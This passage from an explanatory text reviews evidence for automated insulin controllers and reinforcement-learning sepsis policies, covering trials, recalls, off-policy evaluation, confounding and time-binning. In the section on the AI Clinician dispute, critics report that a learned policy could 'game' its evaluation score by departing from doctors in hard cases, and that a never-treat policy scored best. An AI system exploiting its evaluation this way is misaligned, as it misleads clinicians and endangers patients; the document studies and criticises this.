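*Randomized Controlled Trial of Mobile Closed-Loop Control* (Kovatchev, Anderson and colleagues) tested the algorithm on a phone for three months in people aged 14 or older. Time in range was 4.8 percentage points higher than with a pump and sensor alone. The developers then built the same algorithm into an insulin pump made by Tandem Diabetes Care. In a six-month trial of that pump, reported by Brown, Kovatchev and Beck (2019) in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the gain was 11 points. Simulating the algorithm alone would not have predicted this difference. Kovatchev's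 review suggests that the pump version may have done better because it needs fewer parts and wireless connections than the phone version. The two trials also enrolled different people, so the hardware may not explain all of the difference.

The six-month trial took place at seven American university centres. Researchers randomly assigned 112 people to Control-IQ and 56 to a pump and sensor that did not adjust insulin automatically. Nobody monitored them remotely, and all 168 finished. Time in range rose from 61% to 71% with the controller and stayed at 59% in the comparison group. After statistical adjustment, the difference between the groups was 2.6 hours a day. Time below 70 mg/dL was 1.58% with the controller and 2.25% without it. The controller's advantage was largest at about 5 a.m., as its designers had intended, because the algorithm aims for lower glucose late in the night.

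Six months was also long enough for device problems to occur. Brown and colleagues counted 137 in 20,286 days of use, or about one per patient every five months. At that rate, the 18 adults in the hotel trial, who spent a total of 30 patient-days on the controller, had only a small chance of seeing one.

In March 2019, investigators found a software error that sometimes stopped insulin delivery for up to several hours or gave an unintended dose when delivery restarted. They switched off automatic control for the 33 affected patients, for a median of 14 days, until the patients received Tandem's update at home over the internet. The error caused no serious harm. Either it had gone undetected in the simulator and every earlier stage, or it had entered the software along the way.

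The controller group reported 17 adverse events and the comparison group two. Most were episodes of high glucose, almost all caused by failures of the infusion set, the thin tube and needle that carry insulin under the skin. One patient developed ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood when the body lacks insulin. Brown and colleagues suspect that stricter reporting rules for the experimental pump inflated the count. Their measurements support this, since patients recorded raised ketones on 0.07% of days with the controller and 0.15% without it.

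No one in either group had a severe low, meaning one that required help from another person. For the 112 people on the controller, the formula for zero failures gives an upper bound of 2.6% on the chance of a severe low in six months. The investigators had raised the planned size of the trial from 123 to 168 to assess safety better, which lowered this bound from 3.6%. But 2.6% of 100,000 users would be 2,600 people every six months. In the year before the trial, seven of the 168 participants had suffered a severe low. At that rate, a group of 112 would go six months without one about one time in ten. The trial therefore gave strong evidence about average glucose but much weaker evidence about severe lows, the event patients fear most.

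### Limits, suspension and fallback

Control-IQ surrounds its dose calculation with simple rules, which Breton and Kovatchev (2021), in *One Year Real-World Use of the Control-IQ Advanced Hybrid Closed-Loop Technology*, set out. The algorithm predicts glucose 30 minutes ahead and acts on the prediction:

| Predicted glucose | Action |
| --- | --- |
| Below 70 mg/dL | Stop the background flow of insulin |
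| Below 112.5 mg/dL | Reduce the background flow |
| Above 160 mg/dL | Increase the background flow |
| Above 180 mg/dL | Give an extra dose, at most once an hour |

The extra dose is only 60% of the amount that the algorithm calculates would bring glucose to 110 mg/dL. This reduction works because too little insulin is easier to correct than too much. Suppose predicted glucose is 230 mg/dL and, according to the pump's settings, one unit lowers this patient's glucose by 40 mg/dL. The full correction would be 3 units, and the pump gives 1.8. If the patient is unusually sensitive that day and each unit lowers glucose by 60 mg/dL, the full dose would lower it to 50 mg/dL, which is dangerous, while the reduced dose lowers it to 122. If the settings were right, the patient ends at 158 mg/dL, still within the target range, and the controller can add more insulin an hour later.

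Other controllers cap the delivery rate or the total insulin still active in the body. Sensors also sound alarms when glucose is low or approaching a low level. The wearer can then eat sugar, a remedy the controller cannot provide.

If Control-IQ receives no sensor readings for 20 minutes, it stops adjusting insulin and the pump returns to the patient's preset doses. Engineers call this a fallback, a simpler, safer mode that takes over when the controller or its data fail. The Diabetes Assistant had a second fallback, which kept showing trends and alerts if the pump became unavailable. Kovatchev argues for dividing the controller into independent modules, with critical functions present in more than one, so that one component's failure reduces performance without stopping the whole system.

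Preset dosing can be dangerous. If a sensor fails while glucose is falling, the pump returns to a preset insulin rate that is not adjusted for the fall. The advantage of preset dosing is that patients and doctors had long experience with it before the controller existed.

None of these rules deals with a blocked or detached infusion set. The controller responds to rising glucose by increasing the insulin dose, but the insulin never reaches the body. Participants in the six-month trial carried ketone meters, which can reveal the problem only if someone uses them.

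### What happened in routine use

The FDA approved Control-IQ after the six-month trial, as MLO's *FDA approves UVA-developed artificial pancreas* reported, and Tandem released it in January 2020. Breton and Kovatchev then analysed a year of data from people who had uploaded their pump records to Tandem. The developers repeated some of the same stages to extend the product to younger children. *A Randomized Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Children with Type 1 Diabetes* (2020) covered ages 6 to 13 for 16 weeks, and time in range was again 11 points higher than with a pump and sensor. *Safety and Performance of the Tandem t:slim X2 with Control-IQ* describes a pilot for children aged 2 to 5, with a supervised phase away from home and a phase of home use. A larger randomised trial followed.

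| Setting | People on the controller | Length | Time in range (comparison) | Time below 70 mg/dL (comparison) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hotel, phone-based predecessor | 18 | 40 hours | 66.1% (70.7%) | Fewer lows |
| Home trial, ages 14 to 71 | 112 | 26 weeks | 71% (59%) | 1.58% (2.25%) |
| Home trial, ages 2 to 6 | 68 | 13 weeks | 69.3% (55.9%) | No significant difference |
| Routine use, ages 6 and over | 9,010 | 12 months | 73.6% (63.6% before) | About 1% (about 1% before) |

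The gain in time in range was almost the same in routine use as in the trial. *Daytime and nighttime glycemic control with control-IQ technology vs. standard therapy*, which pools seven randomised trials, reports a gain of 11.75 percentage points. The simulator can't provide a good figure to compare with these, because its developers vouched for it only over a single meal and later a single day, not for averages over months.

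Time with low glucose, however, fell in the six-month trial but not in routine use, probably because the comparisons differed. Time below 54 mg/dL even rose slightly in routine use, from 0.10% to 0.15%, an increase of less than a minute a day. Pumps in the trial's comparison group could not predict lows and suspend insulin to prevent them, but almost 99% of the routine users had previously worn a Tandem pump that could. Those pumps already prevented many lows, so Control-IQ had less to improve. Some of the trial's benefit may therefore have come from the suspension rule, which is much simpler than the rest of the controller.

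Breton and Kovatchev, who work at the centre that developed the algorithm, acknowledge that their sample favours early adopters who were comfortable with technology. Their requirement for twelve consecutive months of data also excludes anyone who gave up on the system. They cite a clinic that followed 92 children and young adults using an earlier commercial system, 30% of whom had stopped using automatic control within six months. Neither a simulator nor a two-day hotel stay can show how many patients will stop using a controller.

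Unlike the first trial, the trial in children aged two to six had severe lows. *Improvement in Glucometric Outcomes After Control-IQ Initiation* reports them in two of the 68 children on the controller and one of the 34 in the comparison group. The rates are identical, but three events are far too few to show that the risks are equal. Ketoacidosis also continued to occur. In *Real‐World Experience With Control‐IQ Technology in Saudi Children With Insulin‐Dependent Diabetes*, a series from one clinic, 3% of the children developed it because of technical problems, although none had a severe low.

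### Recalls

The best-documented failures since release have come from the devices around the algorithm. In May 2024 the FDA announced a recall of version 2.7 of the iPhone app that Tandem's customers use with Control-IQ pumps. A software fault made the app crash and restart repeatedly, and the constant communication with the pump drained its battery. Pumps could shut down earlier than their wearers expected, which stops insulin delivery. The agency counted 224 injuries and no deaths, and placed the recall in Class I, its most serious category.

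A recall in 2020 covered the Medtronic MiniMed 670G, the first commercial system in the United States to adjust insulin automatically, and a related pump. The ring that locks the insulin cartridge in place could break or go missing, causing the pump to deliver too much or too little insulin. Medtronic had received more than 26,000 complaints, including reports of 2,175 injuries and one death.

A better model of glucose would not have predicted either fault. The UVA/Padova simulator includes a simulated pump, but no phone app or plastic ring. Engineers find such faults by testing components and then by collecting reports from very large numbers of users. Those reports depend on someone noticing the problem and linking it to the device, and the number of injuries alone does not give a rate.

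### Systems that patients built themselves

From the mid-2010s, some people with diabetes and their families, instead of waiting for approved systems, wrote software that connected commercial sensors and pumps, and published it for free. *In Silico Trials of an Open-Source Android-Based Artificial Pancreas* (Toffanin, Kozak and colleagues, 2019) names three such systems: OpenAPS, AndroidAPS and Loop. None was approved in Europe or the United States at the time, and users built and ran them at their own risk. The evidence came mostly from records that users chose to report, and people who do badly have less reason to send in their data.

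OpenAPS and AndroidAPS share an algorithm with several safety rules. When it calculates that the patient needs more insulin quickly, it gives a series of small doses, each no larger than half the calculated need or 30 minutes' worth of the normal background flow, whichever is smaller. It stops insulin when glucose is below a set threshold and not recovering. If information is missing or contradictory, for instance when it predicts low glucose but glucose is rising, it returns to the preset doses and waits.

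Toffanin and colleagues tested AndroidAPS on the UVA/Padova simulator after people were already using it, the reverse of the usual order. They tried five configurations and varied the virtual patients' sensitivity to insulin by 30% in either direction. They also simulated users who misjudged the dose for a meal by half, or gave it 15 minutes late. In the best configuration, virtual patients spent 91% of the time in range and less than 1% between 54 and 70 mg/dL. They concluded that simulation had proved the algorithm safe and effective, but such a test can't support that strong a conclusion. A 30% change in sensitivity is modest compared with the threefold swings in real patients' needs, and the result came from the best of five configurations.

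*Open-Source Automated Insulin Delivery in Type 1 Diabetes* (Burnside et al., 2022) reports a later randomised trial in New Zealand, which assigned 97 children and adults to a version of AndroidAPS or to an ordinary pump and sensor for 24 weeks. Time in range rose from 61.2% to 71.2% with the open-source system and fell from 57.7% to 54.5% in the comparison group. No one had severe hypoglycaemia.

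The simulation correctly predicted that the system would work but overestimated its performance by about 20 percentage points. Differences in settings and in the mix of ages may account for part of the gap. The rest probably reflects events the simulation left out, such as exercise, illness, completely forgotten meal doses and lost connections to the pump. The 71% matches the result for Control-IQ, whose users started from the same level. The controller that patients had developed, initially without any formal trial, therefore performed about as well as the approved one. In January 2023 the FDA cleared a version of Loop that the non-profit Tidepool had prepared for regulatory review.

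### Controllers that learn

People designed the Control-IQ algorithm around a model of how glucose responds to insulin, but in newer systems a neural network chooses the dose. The Virginia group tested one such system, the Neural-Net Artificial Pancreas, in 2024. The University of Virginia's *Adding AI to Artificial Pancreas Enhances Efficiency, Study Finds* (2024) reports that 15 adults spent 20 hours in a hotel on the network and 20 hours on the group's most advanced conventional controller. Their glucose was in range 86% of the time with the network and 87% with the conventional controller. The network needed a sixth of the computing power, so it could run on the small processor inside a pump.

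*Miniaturized Neural Networks for Deploying Fully Closed Loop Insulin Delivery Systems* (2025) describes a crossover trial of an even smaller successor. Six adults spent a week on the new system and a week on their usual treatment, living as they normally did. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, a 2026 review, reports that the network takes up 11 kilobytes, compared with about 3,500 for the previous version. Without meal announcements, patients on the new system spent 1.6% of the time below 70 mg/dL and 67.7% in range, well below the 86% in range in the hotel trial. However, the hotel trial was a different test with a different network, and dosing insulin without meal announcements is much harder.

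The small network imitates an existing controller, which makes it easier to check than most learned systems. An engineer can repeatedly give both programs the same glucose history and compare their doses, without involving a patient. In one such comparison, 99% of the network's doses were within 0.032 units of the original's, and none differed when glucose was below 70 mg/dL. If the network gives a dose every five minutes, the other 1% comes to about three doses a day, and the size of those differences matters more than the average difference. The doses given just before a low also matter, because the harmful insulin is already in the body by the time glucose reaches 70.

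Networks can also take over one part of the task. In *Enabling fully automated insulin delivery through meal detection and size estimation*, Mosquera-Lopez, Wilson and colleagues (2023) trained a network to detect meals that patients had not announced to the controller, and to dose for them. It detected 83.3% of meals, on average 26 minutes after they began. But 16.6% of its detections were false and would prompt insulin when the patient had not eaten.

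A policy trained by reinforcement learning can depart from what any existing controller or doctor would do. In *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) describe a system they built in Shanghai for hospital patients with type 2 diabetes, whose bodies still make some insulin but respond poorly to it. They used the records of 12,981 patients to train a model that predicts how a patient's glucose will respond to treatment, then trained the policy on that model. They also trained the policy to imitate doctors, to keep doses within a familiar range. The patient model's predictions were off by 2.13 mmol/L (38 mg/dL) on average, about a third of the width of the target range. The FDA's guidance on simulator credibility would not cover the patient model, because it is a learned model.

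The tests came in steps:

- In past cases, the system's doses differed from those of an expert panel by 1.18 units on average. The figure was 1.46 for junior doctors, 1.27 for intermediate ones and 0.95 for senior ones.
- At a second hospital, a panel that did not know which plan was which preferred the system's plan to the treating doctor's in about 65% of cases.
- Specialists then reviewed its recommendations at the bedside for 20 current patients, and found about 70% of them acceptable at first.
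- Finally, 16 patients received treatment based on its recommendations for five days.

In the final trial, average glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L (200 to 155 mg/dL) between the first and last day, and time in the target range rose from 61.4% to 85.5%. Time with low glucose barely changed, and no patient had a severe low. Trials like this are rare. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (Frost, Vaidya and Harris, 2026) found that only three of 50 studies of treatment policies learned from records included a prospective human trial.

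However, the trial had no comparison group, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from the policy. The patients had entered hospital to get their glucose under control and ate standard hospital meals, so their glucose would probably have fallen under a competent doctor too. Doctors also rejected about a tenth of the recommended doses, and those may have been the dangerous ones. The trial therefore tested the policy under doctors' supervision, not on its own.

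These trials are far too small to measure the risk of rare harm well. With no severe lows in 16 patients, the upper bound on the five-day risk of one is 17%. The two Virginia trials and the final Shanghai trial total about 135 patient-days on a learned controller, against more than 20,000 in the Control-IQ trial, which was itself too small to determine the risk of rare harm. Short trials also miss anything that takes time to appear, such as an infection, a change of season or a patient who gradually stops paying attention because the system usually works.

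### Approving changes in advance

A controller that learns is likely to be updated often. Kovatchev has said that a neural network could learn from its user's data. Once it does, it no longer copies the controller tested in earlier trials, and the evidence from those trials applies to it less and less.

In the United States, a manufacturer normally needs a new FDA review before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Congress created an alternative in 2022, the predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer describes future changes when it first applies, and if the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make them later without a new application. In its final guidance of December 2024 for devices that use AI, the FDA asks for a description of the specific modifications, a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, with criteria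 for success, and an assessment of their benefits and risks, including how several changes might interact.

Suppose a company wants to retrain a meal detector once a year on data from new users. Its plan might fix the type of network and the kind of data, and reserve a set of patients whose records the developers never use for training. To be released under the plan, the new version would have to detect at least as many meals as the old one, with no more false detections and no more time with glucose below 70 mg/dL in simulation. The plan would not cover extending the detector to pregnant women, because that changes the intended use.

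The arrangement makes the company commit to its tests before it knows the results, which removes the temptation to relax a criterion that a new version has missed. But because every update has to pass the same tests, any kind of error they can't detect will get through each time. A company writing such a plan in 2010 might well have relied on the 2008 simulator, with its missing lows. Reusing the reserved patients year after year would also gradually turn them into training data, the problem that Oreskes and colleagues described. A cautious plan would therefore replace some of the test patients at each update, release the new version to a small share of users first, and keep the old version ready to restore.

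## Sepsis treatment: judging a policy from past patient records

In sepsis, a faulty immune response to an infection damages the body's own tissues and organs. Sepsis contributes to about one in five deaths worldwide. Blood pressure often falls so low that the organs no longer get enough oxygen. Besides treating the infection, doctors in intensive care can give fluid through a drip to increase blood volume, and vasopressors, which constrict the blood vessels and raise the pressure almost at once.

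Excess fluid collects in the tissues and can damage organs later, and too much vasopressor can cause lasting injury even while the blood pressure looks good. Guidelines recommend a mean arterial pressure of at least 65 mmHg, but doctors disagree about how to reach it. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) gave American critical care physicians the same difficult cases on paper. Without AI advice, the physicians as a group chose an average of between seven and eight different treatments per case.

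Insulin controllers were tested on virtual patients, then on volunteers in hotels, and then in people's homes, but sepsis policies have mostly been tested only on computers. Survival, the outcome that matters most, is observed once per patient, days or weeks after the decisions that affected it. But hospitals have detailed records of many thousands of sepsis patients, and researchers use these records both to train policies and to evaluate them. This kind of evaluation, called off-policy evaluation, estimates how a new policy would perform from records of decisions that people made under a different one.

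### The AI Clinician

Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues described the best-known of these policies, the AI Clinician, in *Nature Medicine* in 2018. Later systems have replaced its tables with neural networks, but many still use the same database, two treatments and four-hour steps.

The developers trained it on MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care records from a Boston hospital. They checked it on about 80,000 patients from other American hospitals, whose records came from the company Philips. They set up the problem in three parts:

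- The state is one of 750 groups. Each four-hour period of a patient's record, with its vital signs, blood tests and other illnesses, goes into the group it most resembles.
- The action combines one of five levels of fluid with one of five levels of vasopressor, which gives 25 choices, including no treatment.
- The reward is +100 if the patient is alive after 90 days and −100 if not. The policy earns nothing for improvements along the way.

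The developers used the records to count how often patients in each state moved to each other state under each treatment. A standard method called policy iteration then found the treatment with the highest expected reward in each state. The table of counts has about 14 million cells (750 × 750 × 25). Another study used 19,275 sepsis patients from the same database, with about 13 periods each, which would supply only about 250,000 moves. Most cells must therefore be empty, and the developers barred the policy from choosing treatments that doctors had rarely tried.

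The 2018 paper reported that the policy had a higher estimated value than the doctors' own decisions. It also reported that patients died least often when their actual doses were close to the recommended ones. On average, the policy recommended more vasopressor and less fluid than the doctors gave.

The AI Clinician advises a doctor, who chooses the dose. In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) called it a proof of concept that was "nowhere near ready" for closed-loop use as a medical device and needed testing on live patients first.

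### Reweighting the doctors' decisions

Importance weighting is the standard way to estimate a new policy's value from old records. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) explains the method for sepsis. Komorowski and two other developers of the AI Clinician co-wrote the paper.

Let H be one patient's history, a sequence of states s and actions a, and let R(H) be the final reward. If a policy π makes the decisions, the probability of that history is

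P_π(H) = p(s₀) × ∏ π(aₜ|sₜ) p(sₜ₊₁|sₜ, aₜ),

where π(aₜ|sₜ) is the chance that the policy chooses action aₜ in state sₜ, and the p terms describe how the patient's body responds. Call the doctors' policy π_b and the new one π_e. The value of the new policy is the average reward over the histories it would produce:

V = Σ P_πe(H) R(H) = Σ P_πb(H) × [P_πe(H) / P_πb(H)] × R(H).

The second sum averages over histories that the doctors produced, and those are the ones in the records. In the ratio, the p terms cancel, because a body responds to a dose in the same way whoever chose it. Only the choices remain, and they give each patient a weight:

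w = ∏ π_e(aₜ|sₜ) / π_b(aₜ|sₜ).

The estimate is then the average of w × R over all patients. The method needs no model of the disease, which is useful when no good model exists. Suppose doctors give a certain dose to half the patients in some state, and the new policy always gives it. Each patient who received it counts double, to stand in for the half who did not. If a patient received a dose that the new policy would never give, their weight is zero and nothing else in their record affects the estimate.

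Some patients have very large weights, so many analysts, including the AI Clinician's developers, divide the total by the sum of the weights instead of the number of patients. This makes the estimate steadier but adds some bias.

The weights are correct only if doctors sometimes chose each action that the new policy would choose, and if the recorded state contains everything that influenced both the doctors' choices and the outcome. Both conditions are hard to meet with sepsis records.

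### From 3,855 patients to 25

The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted records that would carry as much information as the weighted ones:

n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw².

With equal weights this equals the number of patients, and if one patient has nearly all the weight, it is close to 1.

Three days of treatment in four-hour steps means 18 decisions. If the new policy always recommends a single action, a record keeps a non-zero weight only if the doctor made the same choice all 18 times. If they agree half the time, and each agreement is independent of the others, that happens in one record in 2¹⁸, or about 262,000. Higher agreement helps a great deal:

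| Agreement at each decision | Records that match over 18 decisions | Expected matches among 3,855 patients |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 1 in 262,000 | 0.01 |
| 80% | 1.8% | 69 |
| 90% | 15% | 579 |
| 95% | 40% | 1,531 |

Gottesman and colleagues trained a policy much like the AI Clinician, with 750 states and 25 actions, and tested it on 3,855 patients. On average, only 25 had a non-zero weight. These patients had shorter stays, 3.7 four-hour periods compared with 13 for the average patient, because a short record has fewer decisions on which the policy and the doctors can disagree. Even a policy that always chose the doctors' most common action matched the treatment of only 167 patients.

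The paper calls 25 the effective sample size, but 25 is the number of patients with non-zero weights, and the formula for effective sample size can give at most that number. Suppose doctors chose each matching action half the time, so that every decision doubles a patient's weight. If 24 of the 25 patients had three decisions and one had eight, the weights would be 8 for each of the 24 and 256 for the last, and the effective sample size would be 3. Even if all 25 counted equally, a death rate of 21%, the average for these patients, would have a margin of error of about 16 percentage points.

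The study's estimates were as poor as one would expect from these numbers. True values had to lie between −100 and +100, but the estimators that did not divide by the sum of the weights gave results many orders of magnitude outside that range. A simulator built from the same records gave steadier estimates of the policy's value, between about 50 and 70, but these were far too high. By the paper's own approximation, 50 would mean that no patient died, and 70 that no patient died and stays were about half as long. One of the weighted estimators rated the learned policy above the doctors, but it used a reward model whose predictions were also too high. With a weighted estimator that used no reward model, the advantage disappeared, and the policy that appeared to do best was never to treat anyone.

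That last result occurs because the only patients who match a policy of never treating are those whom doctors never treated, and doctors leave patients untreated when they are less ill.

### Sicker patients get more treatment

The same pattern, known as confounding by severity, affects every comparison of treatments in hospital records. In this invented example, a drug prevents a fifth of deaths among both moderately and severely ill patients:

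| | Treated | Deaths among treated | Untreated | Deaths among untreated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moderately ill | 100 | 8 (8%) | 900 | 90 (10%) |
| Severely ill | 900 | 360 (40%) | 100 | 50 (50%) |
| All patients | 1,000 | 368 (37%) | 1,000 | 140 (14%) |

An analyst who knows how ill each patient was can see the drug's benefit by comparing patients within each of the first two rows, but with only the bottom row, the analyst would conclude that the drug kills people. Importance weighting makes this comparison within rows if the recorded state includes severity. If the doctor acted on something the database lacks, such as the look of the patient's skin, the weights are wrong, and more records will not correct them. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a review, states that the assumption of no unmeasured confounding is rarely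 true.

Gaps in the records also distort training. Gottesman and colleagues found that learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all such patients had received aggressive treatment, and many had died, so the algorithm rated aggressive treatment poorly. It had almost no records of very sick patients whom doctors left untreated, so there were no bad outcomes to lower its rating of minimal treatment. *How Consistent are Clinicians?* (2024) cites a similar, earlier explanation, that common treatments for the severely ill have reliably low rewards, while estimates for rare treatments are noisy and may be high by chance. This is the optimizer's curse that Smith and Winkler described, and here it favours the treatments that doctors avoid.

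Some confounding comes from decisions that have little to do with physiology. When a patient is dying and the family and doctors agree to stop life support, staff withdraw vasopressors. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) points out that the records do not label this change of goal. They show doses falling in some of the sickest patients, although guidelines call for more vasopressor as shock worsens. The study found that one model had learned to lower the dose as lactate, a sign of oxygen-starved tissue, went up. A standard measure of how closely a model reproduces the recorded doses did not reveal the fault, because the model was copying the records faithfully. The researchers found it by raising the lactate value in the model's input and watching the dose.

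Confounding can make a learned policy look better than it is. Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, notes that recent studies credit learned policies with outcomes 10–32% better than those of physicians. Rhee tested five families of algorithms, with 14 definitions of reward, on choosing drugs against blood clots, using national registry records of 44,894 stroke patients. The reward was a stand-in for the final outcome, but it also reflected how ill each patient had been on arrival, so a policy could earn credit for a patient's good prognosis. The overall result was null. The E-value, a common check, measures how strong an unrecorded influence would have to be to explain away a result, but it does not examine confounding that enters through the reward. Rhee did find signs that the effect of treatment varied with the severity of the stroke, and offers this as a hypothesis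 for a trial.

### The dispute over the AI Clinician's advice

Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, noticed that a policy of giving no drugs usually scored higher than the doctors in the AI Clinician's results. They rebuilt the system to investigate why. In one patient's record, blood pressure stayed below 65 mmHg for much of a 15-hour stretch while the rebuilt policy recommended no treatment. They argued that a policy could "game the system" by differing from the doctors in hard cases, since the records of those cases would then have almost no weight in its score.

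Komorowski and colleagues replied that Jeter's group had used a different model, with one-hour steps and data from 5,366 patients who had all received both treatments. They also thought the example odd, because the patient's doctors had tolerated a pressure of about 50 mmHg for more than ten hours with little change in the dose, so something outside the record probably explained it. They are right that one patient and a different model are weak evidence of what the AI Clinician would have recommended. But the example does show that a policy can have a high estimated value and still give advice most doctors would reject.

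Komorowski and colleagues agreed that the no-drug policy's score came from the healthiest patients. They denied that this affected the AI Clinician, which recommends more vasopressor than doctors give. That shows the AI Clinician isn't effectively a no-drug policy, but its score could still come from unusual patients. In the similar system that Gottesman and colleagues tested, the patients whose treatment matched the learned policy had stayed for less than a third of the usual time.

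The reply also defended the policy as cautious. More than 5% of the doctors' decisions had matched the recommended action in 513 of the 750 states, and 5% or fewer had in the other 237. A 5% threshold excludes treatments that nobody has tried, but it is of little use for evaluation. If doctors agree with a policy 5% of the time, only one in 8,000 records of three decisions will match it throughout.

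Komorowski and colleagues had also checked their table of transitions by simulating 2.5 million patients under the doctors' policy. The simulated death rate was 22.47% and the real one 22.5%. This shows that the table reproduces the data used to build it, but it is weak evidence about the AI Clinician's policy. That policy would lead to transitions that are rarer in the records, so their estimated probabilities are less certain.

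Jeter and colleagues also objected that the reward ignores blood pressure. The developers had a better answer to this objection. Trials had found no difference in deaths between blood pressure targets in sepsis, and treatments that improve such short-term measures have sometimes made survival worse. A policy rewarded for blood pressure would learn to produce good readings, which might not help patients survive.

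The developers' other evidence, that deaths were lowest when doctors' doses matched the recommendations, is weak because bad policies can produce the same pattern. Gottesman and colleagues plotted deaths against the difference between doctors' doses and their own policy's recommendations, and got the same U shape, with the fewest deaths at zero difference. They also got a U for a policy that chose doses at random and for one that never treated anyone. The sickest patients receive by far the largest doses, so their doses are far from almost any recommendation, good or bad. Komorowski and colleagues mention that their version also averaged the differences over each patient's stay, so a patient who received a litre more fluid than recommended and later a litre less counted as a perfect match.

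### Choices made before training

Researchers must choose how to set up the problem, and small changes in the set-up can change the advice. Gottesman and colleagues sorted patients into 100 groups with a common clustering method that begins from a random starting point. When they repeated this from four other starting points, the new policies agreed with the original on only 26% of treatment choices. With 200 groups, they agreed on 14%. Two of these policies would usually recommend different treatments for the same patient, only because the clustering began from a different point.

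The list of permitted actions matters too. When the same group let an algorithm decide only whether to put patients on a ventilator, it chose ventilation noticeably more often than the doctors did. It had learned to recognise patients who needed more care, but ventilation was the only treatment it could choose. The overuse disappeared once it could also choose fluids and vasopressors.

*Position* (2024), a critique based on more than 17,000 evaluation experiments on sepsis records, found that algorithms' performance varied significantly with the evaluation measure and the definition of the problem. In some set-ups, random policies scored higher than the trained ones.

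A policy also depends on the setting in which its records were made. The review *Beyond Prediction* (2025) summarises an attempt to move the AI Clinician from intensive care to the emergency department, where many sepsis patients arrive. Fewer than 1% of the patients had complete data by the sixth hour, so the software would have had to estimate some of its inputs for nearly everyone. Almost half (49%) received no treatment. In Parker's terms, the emergency department is a new type of use, and the evidence from intensive care does not cover it.

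### Four-hour windows

Doctors and nurses act at irregular times, but most sepsis studies cut the record into equal windows, a practice called binning. Suppose a patient's blood pressure is 50 mmHg for the first half hour of a four-hour window. A nurse then starts a vasopressor, which raises the pressure to 75 for the rest of the window. The average over the window is 72, so the binned record shows a patient with healthy blood pressure who received a vasopressor. Jeter and colleagues warned in 2019 that the AI Clinician could learn from such records to give the drug to patients who don't need it.

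One problem is that the average includes readings taken after the drug had started to work, but a policy at the bedside must choose an action before those readings exist. Tang, Yao, Wiens and Parbhoo studied this misalignment in *Off by a beat* (*npj Digital Medicine*, 2026). Building on that work, Frost and colleagues call the error look-ahead bias and describe the recommended remedy of pairing each action with observations from the window before it.

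This remedy can make the cause of a dose change look like its result. Frost and colleagues took the records of 12,238 intensive-care patients on insulin drips and found every case in which staff had changed the dose after a high or low glucose reading. The typical delay was 14 minutes after a high reading and 8 after a low one, so the reading and the response usually fall in the same window. A 14-minute delay that begins at a random moment has a 77% chance of falling within a single one-hour window and a 94% chance of falling within a single four-hour one. The binned record then pairs the new dose with the previous window's glucose, and the reading that prompted the change appears to be its result. This reversal affected more than 70% of the cases.

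Frost and colleagues measured the damage in a simulation, where they could also see how the trained policies really performed. They used 30 virtual patients from an open-source version of the diabetes simulator. A moderately skilled policy acted as the clinician, making decisions at random intervals of ten minutes to two hours, and its decisions became the "historical" records. The researchers then trained three algorithms, one designed to imitate the clinician and two designed to improve on it. They trained each algorithm 50 times on each of four versions of the records: the original, one resampled to ten-minute steps, one binned into two-hour windows, and one binned into four-hour windows. They then tested the resulting policies on new virtual patients.

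The two algorithms that tried to improve on the clinician clearly did so when trained on records with their original timings. When the records were grouped into four-hour windows, all three algorithms did worse than the clinician, and up to 60% worse than when trained on the original records. The retrospective estimates did not show this failure. Frost and colleagues made these estimates with fitted Q-evaluation, which trains a second model on the records to predict the total reward a policy will earn. Its predictions were reasonably accurate on the original records, but on the grouped records it predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times better than the policies achieved. The second model was trained on the same distorted records as the policy, so it repeated the policy's mistakes.

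The effect may not be the same size in sepsis. Frost and colleagues acknowledge that their virtual patients provide fewer kinds of measurement than real ones, which may make the loss of detail more serious, and that the intervals between decisions were random, whereas real doctors act sooner when a patient gets worse. They did not test algorithms that build a model of the patient. The four-hour case was also a severe test, since a clinician who acts at least every two hours makes several decisions in each window. But vasopressors act much faster than insulin, so a four-hour average may hide more in sepsis.

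*Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Sun and Tang, 2026) compared several step lengths on real sepsis records, where the true answer is unknown. One-hour and two-hour steps gave the best and most stable results overall, although the pattern changed with the training set-up. These scores come from off-policy evaluation, so they give reason to question the usual four-hour default but cannot establish how much better patients would do with shorter steps.

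Frost and colleagues reviewed 50 studies from 2016 to 2026, 43 of which resampled their data. Forty-five of the 50 relied on retrospective evaluation alone, two used a simulated environment, and three ran prospective human trials. Those three, none of which was about sepsis, were the Shanghai insulin study, a study of brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease, and a study of a digital therapy for incontinence after prostate surgery.

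### Remedies that use the records better

Gottesman and colleagues recommend that developers stay close to what doctors already do, because nobody can evaluate a treatment that no one has tried. They also suggest offering the doctor several reasonable options instead of one, which leaves more records with a non-zero weight. *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2019) turned this advice into questions for readers of any such study. It asks whether the algorithm had all the information that influenced the doctors, how many patients the estimate effectively used, and whether the policy will behave as intended on future patients. It concludes that records are more reliable for refining existing practice than for discovering new treatments. This gives up much of the original hope, but the table of matching records supports it, since two-fifths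 of the patients still count at 95% agreement.

Newer algorithms can enforce some of this caution by penalising actions that are rare in the data. Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, notes that this reduces wild guesses but cannot remove confounding. A policy that stays close to the records will tend to reproduce any bias in them.

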